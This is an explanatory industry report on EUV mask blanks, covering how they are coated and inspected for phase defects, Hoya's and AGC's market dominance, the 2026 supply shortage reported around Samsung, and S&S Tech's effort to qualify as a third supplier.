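# Hoya, AGC and the supply of EUV mask blanks

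## How an EUV mask blank is made and inspected

An EUV mask blank is a square plate of special glass, about 15 centimetres on a side, with a mirror coating and a light-absorbing film on top. It is the starting material for the masks used to make the most advanced computer chips, and two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all of the world's supply. Chipmakers build a chip in layers and pattern them by lithography, in which a machine projects the image of a pattern onto a silicon wafer covered with a light-sensitive film called resist. The plate that carries the pattern is called a photomask, or mask, and a blank is that plate before the pattern is written on it.

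Chipmakers still use deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography for most layers, shining light of 193 or 248 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) through a transparent mask. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which almost everything absorbs, including glass and air. An EUV machine therefore works in a vacuum and steers its light with mirrors, and the mask has to be a mirror too. An absorbing film covers the dark parts of the pattern and leaves the mirror bare in the bright parts. Any flaw in the mask's mirror that affects the image prints at every exposure.

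### From glass to mirror

Blank makers start with a glass that has almost no thermal expansion. The mask's mirror absorbs about a third of the light that falls on it, which warms the plate, and ordinary glass would swell and shift the pattern. The makers polish the glass, clean it with wet chemicals, deposit the films and finally coat the plate with resist. On its product page, *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUV) Mask Blanks*, AGC lists these steps and presents itself as the only supplier to do all of them in-house, from making the glass to coating the resist. It quotes a flatness of about 50 nanometres for both sides of the plate. Flatness matters because the light arrives about 6 degrees from the perpendicular, so a bump on the mask moves the image sideways. By simple geometry, a 50-nanometre bump shifts the printed pattern by a little over one nanometre on today's machines, which shrink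 the pattern fourfold.

Blank makers coat the polished glass with a multilayer of 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon films, each pair about 7 nanometres thick. They need many layers because a single surface reflects almost none of the EUV light that strikes it nearly head-on. A little light reflects at every boundary between the two materials. Each pair is roughly half a wavelength thick, so light reflected from one pair travels about one wavelength further than light from the pair above it. The reflections are therefore in phase and reinforce each other. Multilayers of this kind have reached a reflectivity of about 66 per cent.

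A ruthenium cap protects the stack during later cleaning and heating. The absorber, a tantalum-based film, sits on top of the cap. *Physics-Informed Neural Systems for the Simulation of EUV Electromagnetic Wave Diffraction* (2026) uses realistic dimensions: 3 nanometres of molybdenum and 4 of silicon in each pair, and a 2-nanometre cap. The mask maker writes the pattern into the resist on top with an electron beam, then etches away the absorber wherever the mask should be bright.

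All of this recipe is public. *The refined EUV mask model* (2019) describes the internal layers of a then state-of-the-art blank, worked out from measurements of how it reflected X-rays and EUV light. Keeping defects low is a bigger obstacle than achieving high reflectivity. Years before EUV went into production, *Growth and Printability of Multilayer Phase Defects on EUV Mask Blanks*, by Liang, Ultanir and colleagues, already described good reflectivity and uniformity as routine, but nobody had yet shown a blank with few enough defects.

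That requirement determines how the films are applied. Liang and colleagues, who worked at Intel and two US national laboratories, compared three coating methods and explained why blank makers prefer ion beam deposition. In this method, a beam of ions strikes a block of molybdenum or silicon in a vacuum chamber and knocks loose atoms, which settle on the glass. The beam is tightly directed, which keeps stray particles down. Hoya, the market leader, uses ion beam deposition for its critical films, according to *Why Mask Blanks Are Critical*, Semiconductor Engineering's interview with Geoff Akiki, president of Hoya LSI.

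The machines come largely from one American company, Veeco Instruments. LEDinside's *Veeco IBD System Achieves Breakthrough Defect Reduction in EUV Mask Blanks* reports that in 2012 Sematech, a chip industry research consortium, used a Veeco system to cut the defects in its multilayers significantly. It is less clear how completely blank makers now depend on Veeco. Jinho Ahn, a professor at Hanyang University, told the Korean trade outlet TheElec that no company could make EUV blanks without Veeco's machines and that most Japanese makers used them. At the time, the Korean firm S&S Tech was still planning to install its own. SemiAnalysis' *The Transformation of Veeco* also says Veeco has a "complete monopoly".

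Veeco makes a milder claim in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it filed with the US securities regulator in early 2026, where it says it has a "leading position" in equipment for EUV blanks. Semiconductor Today's *Veeco’s Q2 results exceed guidance*, from August 2026, still lists EUV mask blank systems as part of Veeco's semiconductor segment. Veeco's lead is well attested and current. The stronger claim, that nobody can do without its machines, rests on a professor's remark and an analyst's judgement, and neither is recent enough to settle the matter for 2026. The business may soon change owners, because Veeco agreed in September 2025 to merge with Axcelis, another US equipment maker. The two were still waiting for a decision from China's competition authority in November 2026, according to Evertiq's *Axcelis and Veeco push merger closing to Q1 2027* (2026).

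### Phase defects and the arithmetic of yield

A particle on top of the mirror blocks light, but a flaw underneath the mirror is more troublesome. If a speck or pit a few nanometres across is left on the glass, the films deposited over it follow its shape, and the bump or dip continues up through the stack. The surface still reflects light, but from the wrong height. *Phase defect*, a glossary entry by the Japanese inspection-machine maker Lasertec, distinguishes amplitude defects, which weaken the reflected light, from phase defects, which shift its waves out of step.

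A bump that raises the multilayer by only 3.4 nanometres is enough to make a bright patch of the mask print dark. Light reflected from the bump travels 3.4 nanometres less in each direction, or 6.8 nanometres less in total, which is about half of the 13.5-nanometre wavelength. Its crests therefore line up with the troughs of light reflected from the surrounding mirror, and the two cancel where they overlap.

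Much smaller bumps also do harm. Liang and colleagues placed squares of hardened resist, 48 nanometres thick and 20 to 100 nanometres wide, on polished quartz. They coated the plate with a multilayer, added absorber lines at varying distances from the buried squares, and printed the pattern on wafers. A bump 3 nanometres high and 55 wide, midway between two lines, changed the width of a printed 50-nanometre gap by 20 per cent. Today's patterns are finer and tolerate less error. *Actinic Characterization of EUV Bump-Type Phase Defects*, by Goldberg, Mochi and Liang, reports that bumps less than 1.5 nanometres high (a handful of atoms) and some tens of nanometres wide can significantly disturb the image.

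The coating process can shrink or magnify defects beneath the layers. Depositing atoms at a steep slant makes the layers more even but magnifies these defects. Liang and colleagues report that near-perpendicular deposition reduces a 30-nanometre particle to a 3-nanometre bump, whereas at a slant a much smaller particle can produce a bump of the same size. They also describe a smoothing process that combines a chosen deposition angle with etching between coats. In their experiment, it buried every planted square narrower than 50 nanometres without a trace. Finding such settings can take a firm years, even with the right machine.

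The printed field on an EUV mask measures 10.4 by 13.2 centimetres, or about 137 square centimetres. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of blanks with no defects in a field of area A is e^(−DA). The table gives this share for three illustrative defect densities, to show roughly how low the density must be. None of the densities is a figure from Hoya or AGC.

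| Defects per square cm | Average number in the field | Blanks with none | Blanks with three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | about 1 in 900,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 25% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 87% | over 99.9% |

If a factory cuts its defect density from 0.1 to 0.01, it goes from selling nothing to being able to sell a quarter of its output as clean. Another tenfold cut more than triples the clean output of the same machines. Real defects tend to cluster, so more blanks are clean than the formula predicts for the same average density, but clean output still rises steeply as the density falls.

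Actual yields are trade secrets. Akiki told Semiconductor Engineering that Hoya's were high, though nobody reaches 100 per cent. Akiki said a maker can reduce defects by running more slowly, but its customers want the machines producing every second. Akiki added that when a maker adopts new film materials, it has to learn again what defects to expect.

Larger masks would make defect-free blanks harder to produce. Huang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers*, reports that the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which builds the EUV machines, want to replace the 6-inch mask with a 12-inch one for high-NA EUV. These newer machines print finer detail but, with today's masks, only half the area per exposure. TSMC plans a pilot line by 2031 and full readiness by 2033. Doubling the printed area on a mask would square the probability of a defect-free blank, lowering it from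 25 per cent to 6 at 0.01 defects per square centimetre, and from 87 per cent to 76 at 0.001.

The last column of the table matters because a blank with a few defects is often still usable. A defect between two narrow lines may join them, but the same defect under a line has no effect because the absorber covers it. A mask maker who knows where the defects are can shift the whole pattern slightly on the plate until each one lies under absorber. In the illustrative case of 0.01 defects per square centimetre, a mask maker able to hide three defects could use 95 blanks in 100 instead of 25. A pattern that leaves most of the plate dark can hide far more defects than one that is mostly open mirror. "Defect-free" is therefore a matter of grade, and a blank that is good enough for one layer may be useless for another. A blank's value also depends on how accurate its defect map is.

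### Finding defects a nanometre high

Inspectors look for those flaws in two ways. Optical inspection uses laser light with a much longer wavelength than EUV. It is fast and good at finding particles and scratches, but the light penetrates only the top of the multilayer and responds mainly to the shape of the surface. Actinic inspection uses 13.5-nanometre light, the same wavelength the lithography machine uses, which enters the multilayer and reflects from it as it will in production. Akiki described optical inspection at Hoya as useful for screening and actinic inspection as the standard that matters.

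The actinic blank tool works in dark field, meaning its camera collects only scattered light. A perfect mirror looks black, and a defect shows up as a bright point even when it is far smaller than a pixel. *High Magnification Review Function for defect location accuracy improvement* (Yamane, Terasawa and colleagues, 2013), a set of symposium slides, describes a prototype that scanned a whole blank in about 45 minutes at 26-fold magnification, with each pixel covering 460 nanometres of the mask. Pattern shifting depends on the second step, in which the tool returned to the suspect spots at 1,200-fold magnification, with 10-nanometre pixels, and took about five minutes for ten defects. Repeated measurements of a defect's position, relative to a reference mark on the plate, varied by about 15 nanometres, against a target of 20.

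Yamane and colleagues also found that the strength of the actinic signal often did not match a defect's surface size as measured by a fine mechanical probe. Some defects grow through the stack at an angle, so the bump on top is not directly above its cause. Surface measurements alone are therefore a poor guide to what will print. *Advances in the detection capability on actinic blank inspection* (2016) reports a later test of whether the prototype actinic tool missed any defects. Optical tools inspected the same blank and found no further phase defects. The tool's developers ran this test, and it covered only one blank.

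The tool came out of a long public programme. Proof-of-concept work began in 2001 in MIRAI, a Japanese semiconductor research project, and a successor consortium built a machine that could inspect a full blank. According to Lasertec (2017), the company spent five years from 2011 developing a production version with EIDEC, a Japan-based consortium for EUV infrastructure, in work sponsored by the government agency NEDO. Lasertec launched it in April 2017 as the ABICS E120. Within about two years, every supplier of EUV blanks was using actinic tools to qualify its product. A competitor would have to repeat some sixteen years of work for a market with very few customers, which probably protects Lasertec's position as much as any patent does.

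The 2013 trials tested detection on planted bumps about 1 nanometre high and between 32 and 70 nanometres wide. Detection improved during that year after engineers stiffened the moving stage against vibration. For the next generation, Lasertec aimed to detect defects 1 nanometre high and 30 nanometres wide, and to locate them to within 10 nanometres. Lasertec (2024) announced that generation, the ABICS E320, in December 2024 for the smaller phase defects that matter in high-NA lithography, but gave no sensitivity figure for the finished machine. Wang, Miyakawa and colleagues (2015) detected a planted defect only 0.35 nanometres high with an EUV microscope at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but that is a research instrument, not a machine for screening a factory's output.

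No competing actinic tool for production blanks appears to be on sale, though other companies sell tools for related work. Electronic Design's *KLA-Tencor debuts FlashScan for inspection of optical and EUV reticle blanks* describes a line of blank inspection tools from the American company now called KLA ("reticle" is another word for mask). FlashScan competes for the optical part of the work, including finding particles that land on a blank during manufacture or shipping. EUV Tech, another American company, sells to Hoya, but it specialises in measuring how films reflect EUV light rather than finding defects.

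### Blanks and patterned masks are separate markets

According to investor slides from Lasertec (2022), its ABICS machine inspects blanks, while its ACTIS machine inspects finished masks, which already carry the pattern. Blank makers need ABICS, whereas ACTIS is for mask shops and chip factories, which keep inspecting a mask throughout its working life. Claims about Lasertec's monopoly often treat these two businesses as one. Fortune (2024), for example, wrote that March of a "near-monopoly" in inspection for EUV operations, without specifying what was being inspected.

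Inspecting a patterned mask is also a different technical task from inspecting a blank, where anything bright is suspect. A patterned-mask tool must resolve the pattern and pick out the one feature that differs from its neighbours, which takes sharper optics and a brighter light source. Lasertec (2025) dates the first ACTIS to 2019, two years after ABICS, and calls it the first actinic system of its kind in the world. Customers have partial substitutes for inspecting patterned masks, however. Tools that use DUV light, including one sold by Lasertec, can inspect EUV masks for many pattern errors. They miss phase defects in the multilayer, and they cannot inspect a mask through the thin silicon membrane that some chipmakers stretch over it to keep dust off. A monopoly on actinic inspection of patterned masks therefore covers only part of patterned-mask inspection. The substitutes are weaker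 for blanks, because buyers are mainly looking for phase defects.

The same distinction matters in judging the allegations that Scorpion Capital made against Lasertec in June 2024. Scorpion, an American short seller that profits when a company's shares fall, called Lasertec a "colossal fraud" and alleged that ACTIS had a fatally flawed light source, as Fortune (2024) reported. Lasertec's *Statement Regarding Some Report in Circulation* (2024), published the same day, denies improper accounting. The company then published sales and orders by product, which showed steadily growing orders for ACTIS, according to *JPMorgan maintains neutral rating on Lasertec shares amid controversy* (2024). In *Lasertec Corp. (6920 JP)* (2024), GMT Research, an outside firm that specialises in accounting, shared the concern about excessive inventory but did not think Scorpion had demonstrated fraud. The technical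 allegation concerned the machine for patterned masks, so even if true it would have little bearing on the inspection of blanks.

Lasertec's high profit margin is consistent with having few competitors. Quartr's *Lasertec (6920) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives sales of 128.3 billion yen and an operating profit of 63.0 billion for the six months to December 2025, a margin of 49 per cent. dpa-AFX's *Lasertec Corporation Full Year Profit Falls* (2026) reported that profit for the full year to June 2026 was 77.5 billion yen, down from the year before. These totals cover every product the company sells, so they do not show how much of the margin comes from the few customers who make EUV blanks.

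## How Hoya and AGC divide the market, and the shortage of 2026

Hoya and AGC were both glass makers before they made EUV blanks. Hoya began in Tokyo in 1941 as an optical glass plant and entered the mask blank business in 1974, according to Morningstar's *Hoya Corp*. It had therefore sold blanks to chipmakers for decades before EUV lithography went into production. Most of its revenue now comes from eyeglass lenses and other health products, but most of its profit comes from the Information Technology segment, which includes mask blanks. That segment made an operating profit of 186 billion yen in FY25, the year to March 2026, against 107 billion for health care, according to Hoya's *A 10-Minute Synopsis of the Integrated Report 2026* (2026). Hoya describes its strategy there as being a "big fish in a small pond", which means looking for markets with few competitors that it can dominate.

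AGC, a maker of glass and chemicals, worked with the Sematech consortium to develop a process for the mirror's protective cap. Its subsidiary AGC Electronics makes the blanks in Koriyama, in Japan's Fukushima prefecture. In April 2023, AGC announced an expansion there that would start production in January 2024 and raise the group's capacity by about 30 per cent in 2025 (AGC, 2023).

### What the market shares count

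Hoya has 70 to 75 per cent of the world market for EUV blanks and AGC has 20 to 25 per cent, according to an industry estimate from November 2026 reported in 东方财富网's *空白掩膜版供需矛盾凸显* (2026). The article, on the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney, does not specify whether the shares are by number of blanks or by value. Morningstar's *7741*, an analyst's page named after Hoya's stock code, puts Hoya's share of EUV blanks slightly higher, at more than 75 per cent, and its share of all mask blanks at more than 60 per cent.

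According to *EUV光罩基板的全球市場*, a report by the market-research firm QYResearch, the two largest suppliers together took 93.7 per cent of revenue in 2024, in a market worth about $259 million. That is consistent with the industry estimate, whose ranges add up to between 90 and 100 per cent. Hoya's share of revenue is probably larger than its share of plates, because it concentrates on the most advanced and expensive grades.

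QYResearch attributes 6.3 per cent of the market, about $16 million, to firms other than Hoya and AGC, but it is unclear which firms made those sales. It lists S&S Tech, the American equipment maker Applied Materials and the American mask maker Photronics. However, its table of contents shows sales figures only for Hoya and AGC, and in late 2026 S&S Tech was still trying to qualify its blank at Samsung. The 6.3 per cent may consist of development samples, or it may be an error in the estimate. Hoya and AGC can fairly be said to supply "nearly all" the blanks that chipmakers use in production.

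The market is tiny compared with the industry that depends on it. ASML's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 11.7 billion euros, as 박 (2026) reported in *ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장*. That is more than 40 times what the world spent on EUV blanks in 2024. QYResearch expected blank sales to grow by about 12.5 per cent a year and reach $610 million in 2031. Hoya has recently grown faster than that. Even so, a newcomer that won a tenth of the 2031 market would have sales of only about $61 million a year from which to recover the costs of years of development.

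### Samsung's request

The most detailed account of the shortage concerns Samsung Electronics, which makes memory chips and logic chips (such as processors), some of the latter for other companies. The account comes from a Korean press report, based on unnamed semiconductor industry sources, that Chinese outlets relayed in November 2026. According to Eastmoney, Samsung's chip purchasing department simulated its 2027 production, concluded that it would need many more EUV blanks and asked Hoya to increase supply. Hoya reportedly replied that other chipmakers' demand was also rising sharply and that it could not easily meet the request in full.

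Samsung will use about 5,500 EUV blanks in 2026, according to the same report, and its simulation shows use growing by about 25 per cent a year for three years. At that rate it would need about 6,900 in 2027, 8,600 in 2028 and 10,700 in 2029. Much of the growth comes from newer manufacturing processes, which need more EUV layers and therefore more masks for each chip design. In the table of reported numbers, 1b, 1c and 1d are successive generations of DRAM, the main working memory of computers.

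| Samsung process | EUV masks needed |
|---|---|
| DRAM 1b | 4 to 5 |
| DRAM 1c | 6 to 7 |
| DRAM 1d (volume production expected in the second half of 2027) | about 10 |
| Logic, 4 nm | 15 to 16 |
| Logic, 3 nm | about 20 |
| Logic, 2 nm | 25 to 27 |

At these rates, 5,500 blanks would make 550 sets of masks for 1d memory, or a little over 200 sets for 2-nanometre logic, if every blank became a good mask and the factory needed no spares. Because one set can print many wafers, demand for blanks depends less on how many chips a company sells than on how many designs it introduces, how many production lines need their own copy of a mask set and how often masks wear out. Samsung's memory and logic businesses are both increasing its demand for blanks. Samsung uses its 4-nanometre process for phone processors and for the base layer of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI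 processors, and it is expanding development and production at 2 nanometres.

Some coverage went further than the original claim. *DRAM涨价潮再添一把火！EUV掩膜也卡脖子* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, reports that Hoya told Samsung its 2027 capacity was limited, and concludes that Samsung will have to slow its DRAM expansion and that memory prices will stay high. That conclusion is doubtful, because a company short of blanks can choose which masks to make first, and a set of ten masks for a high-volume memory chip is an obvious priority. New logic designs, which need more than twice as many blanks each and often sell in smaller numbers, would probably wait longer.

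Samsung's shift from AGC to Hoya also contributed to the shortage. Samsung used to buy about 80 per cent of its EUV blanks from Hoya and 20 per cent from AGC. Hoya's share rose to more than 90 per cent after quality problems with AGC's product and changes in specifications, according to Eastmoney. The report doesn't give the date of the shift or details of the faults.

If Hoya supplies 90 per cent of Samsung's blanks, it delivers about 4,950 in 2026 and would have to deliver about 6,190 in 2027, an increase of 25 per cent. If AGC supplied a fifth of Samsung's blanks in 2027, as it once did, Hoya would need to deliver only 5,500, an increase of 11 per cent, which is about the growth Hoya had planned for. Samsung's problem is therefore at least partly that it lacks a second supplier whose blanks it will accept. AGC may have spare capacity after its expansion, but Samsung can't use it until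 AGC's blanks pass its tests.

### Hoya's capacity until 2028

Hoya's own statements make the reported reply believable. Its sales of EUV blanks were weak in 2023, when chipmakers were running down their stocks, but sales in July to September 2024 were more than 40 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Hoya's *Transcript of FY24 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). Hoya then decided to start new production lines from late 2024, which it expected to cover growth for about two years. When an analyst on the call pointed out that makers of lithography machines had cut their shipment forecasts, Eiichiro Ikeda, Hoya's chief executive, answered that the main customers had not changed their figures for blanks, so the company was going ahead. He was then planning for average growth of a little over 10 per cent a year.

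The next limit was floor space. In January 2026 Ikeda told analysts that Hoya could handle demand through FY27, which ends in March 2028, by adding equipment to its existing cleanrooms, but would need a new factory from FY28. In Hoya's *FY25 Q3 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Ikeda still expected medium-term EUV growth of "10% plus". Hoya's output may therefore still grow in 2027, up to a ceiling set by the number of machines its existing buildings can hold.

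In April 2026 Hoya announced a new plant in Singapore at an initial cost of about 42 billion yen, roughly equal to QYResearch's figure for the entire world market in 2024. The plant will stand next to Hoya's existing Singapore site and start operating in FY28, according to Hoya's *Review of Operations*, so its first blanks will arrive in April 2028 at the earliest. Ryo Hirooka, Hoya's chief financial officer, says in *Highlights of FY2025* that the plant is meant to meet growing demand from existing customers, and that Hoya will spend most of the money from FY27 onward.

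Demand has since exceeded the plan. In July 2026 Ikeda said that EUV sales were stronger than the company had forecast and would probably grow by about 20 per cent, according to Hoya's *2027年3月期第1四半期決算説明会トランスクリプト* (2026). Eastmoney reports that they grew by more than 25 per cent in the following quarter. Two years of growth at 20 per cent would raise sales by 44 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if annual growth were 10 per cent. Part of the increase comes from higher prices, so the number of plates has grown more slowly than sales, though Ikeda said in July that it was hard to separate the effects of price and volume.

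ASML also expects to ship about 65 EUV machines in 2026, over 50 per cent more than in 2025, according to 박. Nam (2026), in *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans*, reports that ASML intends to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and again in 2028, and warns that even this may not satisfy its customers. Demand for blanks does not rise in proportion to the number of machines, since one mask can serve many wafers. But new factories need their own masks, and many of these machines will be running before the Singapore plant opens.

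Hoya can afford to build. Its Information Technology segment had an operating margin of 54.1 per cent in FY24 and 52.5 per cent in FY25. From April to June 2026 the margin was 55.1 per cent, or about 54 per cent without a one-off refund of US tariffs. In October 2024 Hirooka had called 50 per cent "a very high hurdle" and expected a margin in the forties. The segment also sells glass for hard disks, masks for display panels and optical parts, so the margin on EUV blanks alone may be higher or lower.

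The new plant will reduce profits only modestly. Hoya depreciates its equipment over three years, so even if the whole 42 billion yen went on equipment, depreciation would be 14 billion yen a year, less than a tenth of the segment's FY25 profit. The slump of 2023 better explains Hoya's caution about building earlier. The segment's margin fell to 47.1 per cent in the year to March 2024, when customers for both chip blanks and hard-disk glass were using up their stocks, and unneeded production lines would have reduced it further.

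AGC's expansion is small compared with the growth in demand. If its share of world capacity was about the same as its share of sales, 20 to 25 per cent, a 30 per cent increase added only 6 to 8 per cent to world supply. That is about four months of growth at the rate Hoya expected for 2026.

### Phase-shift blanks and the contest for new processes

Hoya defends its lead mainly by introducing new kinds of blank early, most importantly the phase-shift blank. An ordinary absorber only darkens parts of the mask, and light from the bright parts still spreads a little into the dark ones, blurring the edges of the printed pattern. The absorber of a phase-shift mask reflects a small amount of light about half a wavelength out of step with light from the bare mirror. The two cancel where they overlap at the edge of a feature, which makes the edge sharper. Mask designers use this cancellation deliberately,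 but the same kind of cancellation spoils the image when it comes from a buried bump.

The blank maker deposits the phase-shifting film, so much of the mask's optical quality is settled before the mask shop receives the plate. Ikeda told analysts in July 2026 that chipmakers were already using phase-shift blanks in considerable numbers for mass production at 2 nanometres. The film materials will change again for the next two generations, A14 and A10, and Ikeda expects both the number of EUV layers and the number that need phase-shift masks to rise. Each change of material gives rivals an opening, because everyone has to learn what defects the new film brings. It also favours a supplier that works with the chipmaker while the process is in development. In 2024 Hoya said it aimed to be the first supplier that customers certify for each new process, and to hold 100 per cent of the market for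 the most advanced ones.

Phase-shift blanks have also opened sales to customers Hoya "had not previously served extensively", according to its *FAQs Related to Q2 FY25 Results* (2025), which does not name them. Hoya's *FY25 Q2 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) reports a growing number of customers for its high-end EUV products. Both are Hoya's own remarks to investors, but they fit Samsung's reported shift towards Hoya.

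Hoya also charges more for blanks with fewer defects. A chipmaker that gets better at hiding defects under the pattern can buy a cheaper grade.

Ikeda said in July that making more high-value blanks generally lowers the number of plates a line can produce. The move to 2 nanometres therefore makes the shortage somewhat worse, but reducing defects can raise both price and output. Better yields are thus the main source of extra blanks that does not require a new building, though Hoya does not publish how much its yields have improved.

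Income from advanced blanks also helps Hoya protect its older products. Customers ask every year for lower prices on blanks for the 7- and 5-nanometre generations and on ordinary, non-phase-shifting blanks. Ikeda said in January 2026 that growth in advanced products lets Hoya grant these discounts, which keeps customers satisfied and stops rivals from gaining share. This makes it hard for AGC or a newcomer to take share from Hoya. The older blanks are technically easiest to match, but their prices fall every year, and the profitable ones require a film that Hoya already sells in volume.

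Hoya nevertheless writes in its *Review of Operations* that some customers may gradually move to several suppliers of EUV blanks, and that it intends to keep its lead by staying ahead in the most advanced processes. Asked in January about Korean competition, Ikeda replied that some customers were evaluating a second supplier, as they had before, and that Hoya's position would not change even if that supplier became a Korean firm instead of a Japanese one. If he is right, the newcomer would mostly take orders from AGC. AGC has already lost more than half of its former share of Samsung's purchases, which gives this view some support. But Ikeda was speaking before the shortage became public, and a customer whose main supplier has turned down part of its order has a stronger reason to pay for testing another.

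### Few sites and little slack

The Singapore expansion will increase the supply of blanks without making production much less concentrated geographically. Hoya is building beside a plant it already runs, so a fire, a power failure or a local shipping problem could affect both plants. AGC's production in Koriyama is far enough away that one accident is unlikely to stop both companies, but neither could replace the other. If AGC stopped, Hoya would have to supply another 20 to 25 per cent of world demand when it is already turning down orders. If Hoya stopped, AGC would have to quadruple its output, and its customers would first have to qualify its blanks for the layers where they now use Hoya's.

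Chip production would continue for a while, because factories could keep using the masks they had. A shortage would first delay masks for new designs and then replacements for worn ones. Chipmakers can also keep stocks of blanks. Hirooka recalled that after a cyberattack hit Hoya in 2024, just as demand was recovering, customers for chip blanks and hard-disk glass worked to build up their inventories. The attack hurt Hoya's eyeglass business most, and blank sales kept growing strongly.

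Chipmakers can stockpile blanks much more easily when the supplier has spare capacity. In 2026, any blank that one chipmaker stores is unavailable to another, and worried customers may order more than they need, so some of the current demand may be stockpiling. Samsung's reported forecast is less open to that doubt because it is based on the number of masks each process needs, but Hoya has to use all its customers' combined orders to decide how much capacity to build. Those orders fell sharply in 2023 once customers had enough blanks in stock.

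## A Korean firm's attempt to become the third supplier

S&S Tech has made mask blanks in Korea for more than twenty years, but Samsung does not yet use its EUV blanks in production. The company started in Daegu in 2001 and was the first in Korea to develop and make blanks. It sells them for DUV lithography and display panels, and TheElec lists Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix among its customers. In October, the Korean broker DS Investment & Securities (2025) expected the company's blank sales that year to be about 160 billion won for displays and about 80 billion won for chips.

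S&S Tech's experience in coating, cleaning and shipping DUV plates helps only in part, because a DUV blank is transparent and has no multilayer in which a speck can cause a phase defect. The company began its EUV programme in 2017. According to its *Investors Relations* (2026), a set of slides for shareholders, it settled the structure of its EUV blank between 2020 and 2022, worked on controlling defects in 2023 and 2024, and planned to enter the market from 2025.

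### Five years of target dates

In December 2021, S&S Tech planned to start mass production in 2024, according to *S&S Tech focusing on removing defects on EUV blank mask* (Jang, 2021). The company had just reduced the number of defects to below a hundred. If that count covers a whole plate, the density was up to 0.4 per square centimetre, about 40 times the level at which a quarter of blanks would have no defects. Jang adds that existing blanks could have no defects larger than 60 nanometres, while the limit for EUV was 30, so S&S Tech also had to remove defects that it could previously ignore. Mass production did not begin in 2024. According to its roadmap, the company was still working on defects that year.

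Meanwhile S&S Tech was building a factory in Yongin, a city south of Seoul that is closer to its customers. Construction began in July 2021 and ended in October 2025, and Asia Business Daily's *S&S Tech Completes "Yongin EUV-dedicated Center"* puts the investment at about 100 billion won. That is twice the company's operating profit for 2025, but about a quarter of what Hoya plans to spend in Singapore. S&S Tech moved its existing EUV lines there from Daegu. The move may have slowed its progress with Samsung, because a chipmaker wants to test samples from the line that will supply it.

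The factory was ready before the blanks were. In July 2025 the goal was to pass final certification by the end of the year, according to DIGITIMES's *Samsung, S&S Tech advance EUV mask localization*, but that did not happen. In January 2026 Tsai and Kuo's *Samsung will adopt South Korea-made mask blanks to EUV process* reported that Samsung was in its final evaluation and would introduce Korean blanks in the second quarter at the earliest. When that quarter began, Samsung was only starting to test them on its 4-nanometre production line, according to DIGITIMES's *Samsung tests domestic EUV masks to cut Japan reliance at 4nm*. In November the blanks were still in final evaluation. Eastmoney reports that their main film properties met Samsung's requirements, but particle counts and some other measures still had to improve.

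DS Investment & Securities had forecast that S&S Tech would sell 15 to 20 billion won of EUV blanks in 2026, and called the figure conservative. The broker was recommending the shares at the time, as it did for 98.8 per cent of the companies it rated. S&S Tech is unlikely to reach the forecast without production orders from Samsung.

### What qualification involves

Qualification is the series of tests that a blank must pass before a chipmaker uses it in production. Engineers first measure the plate's flatness, how much light its multilayer reflects and the wavelength at which it reflects most, and check that these values hold across the whole plate.

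Stern, Grimbergen and colleagues (2023), engineers at the American equipment maker Applied Materials, list several requirements for the absorber itself in *Identifying new absorber materials for EUV photomasks*. The film must be stable and uniform, the resist must stick to it, and it must etch at a reasonable rate without damaging the layers around it. A blank with excellent optical properties can still fail if the mask shop cannot etch it cleanly.

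After counting particles and buried defects, the mask shop turns sample blanks into trial masks. The chip factory prints wafers with these masks and compares the line widths and errors with those from masks made on the current supplier's blanks. The tests are slow because a wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced factory before it yields finished chips, and strict because one bad mask can spoil wafers worth far more than any saving on the blank.

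The supplier must also make the same plate consistently. If Samsung wanted 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one blank in a hundred was faulty, S&S Tech would have to deliver about 300 blanks in a row without a fault, which is nearly three weeks of Samsung's entire consumption. At a fault rate of exactly one in a hundred, the chance of n good blanks in a row is 0.99^n, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. Samsung's real thresholds are not public, but a small production line would take a long time to meet any similar standard. If engineers change the process to remove a source of particles, they may have to start the count again.

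S&S Tech met the film requirements first, probably because films are easier to control than particles. Engineers control film thickness and composition through machine settings, and a setting that works on one plate generally works on the next. Particles come from chamber walls, handling robots and shipping boxes, and the maker has to trace each source separately.

That work depends on fast inspection. In 2021 S&S Tech planned to add inspection equipment the following year, but to have a third party in Japan inspect its multilayers. A maker with its own actinic inspection machine can check a plate and adjust the coating process within hours, while one that ships plates abroad waits much longer for the results. It is unclear whether S&S Tech has since bought an actinic machine from Lasertec, or how much it has spent on inspection.

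### Why Samsung wants a Korean source

In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used in chips and displays: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Japan cited security concerns, but the two governments were also disputing compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies before and during the Second World War. In August Japan removed Korea from its list of countries with simplified export procedures. It lifted the controls on the three materials in March 2023 and restored Korea to the list that summer.

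Mask blanks were not among the three materials, but Korean chipmakers learned from the dispute that politics could interrupt supplies for which they had few alternatives. S&S Tech had begun its EUV work two years earlier, and the restrictions later gave its customers a reason to support the programme. Samsung and one other holder together own 8.0 per cent of the company, according to DS Investment & Securities.

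A Korean blank would reduce Samsung's dependence on Japan but not end it. S&S Tech chose American deposition machines from Veeco, but the only actinic inspection machines for production blanks come from Lasertec in Japan. AGC says it is the only company that makes everything from the glass to the resist coating in-house. If that is right, S&S Tech also has to buy materials from other firms.

Samsung could also hope to pay less, though estimates of the saving are rough. DS Investment & Securities puts Hoya's operating margin on EUV blanks above 70 per cent. The broker assumed a 30 per cent margin on DUV blanks and worked out the EUV margin needed to bring the whole segment to about 50 per cent, so its estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If the estimate is right, a blank that Hoya sells for 100 costs it less than 30. A newcomer with costs of 60, more than double Hoya's, could charge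 80 and still keep a quarter of the price as profit.

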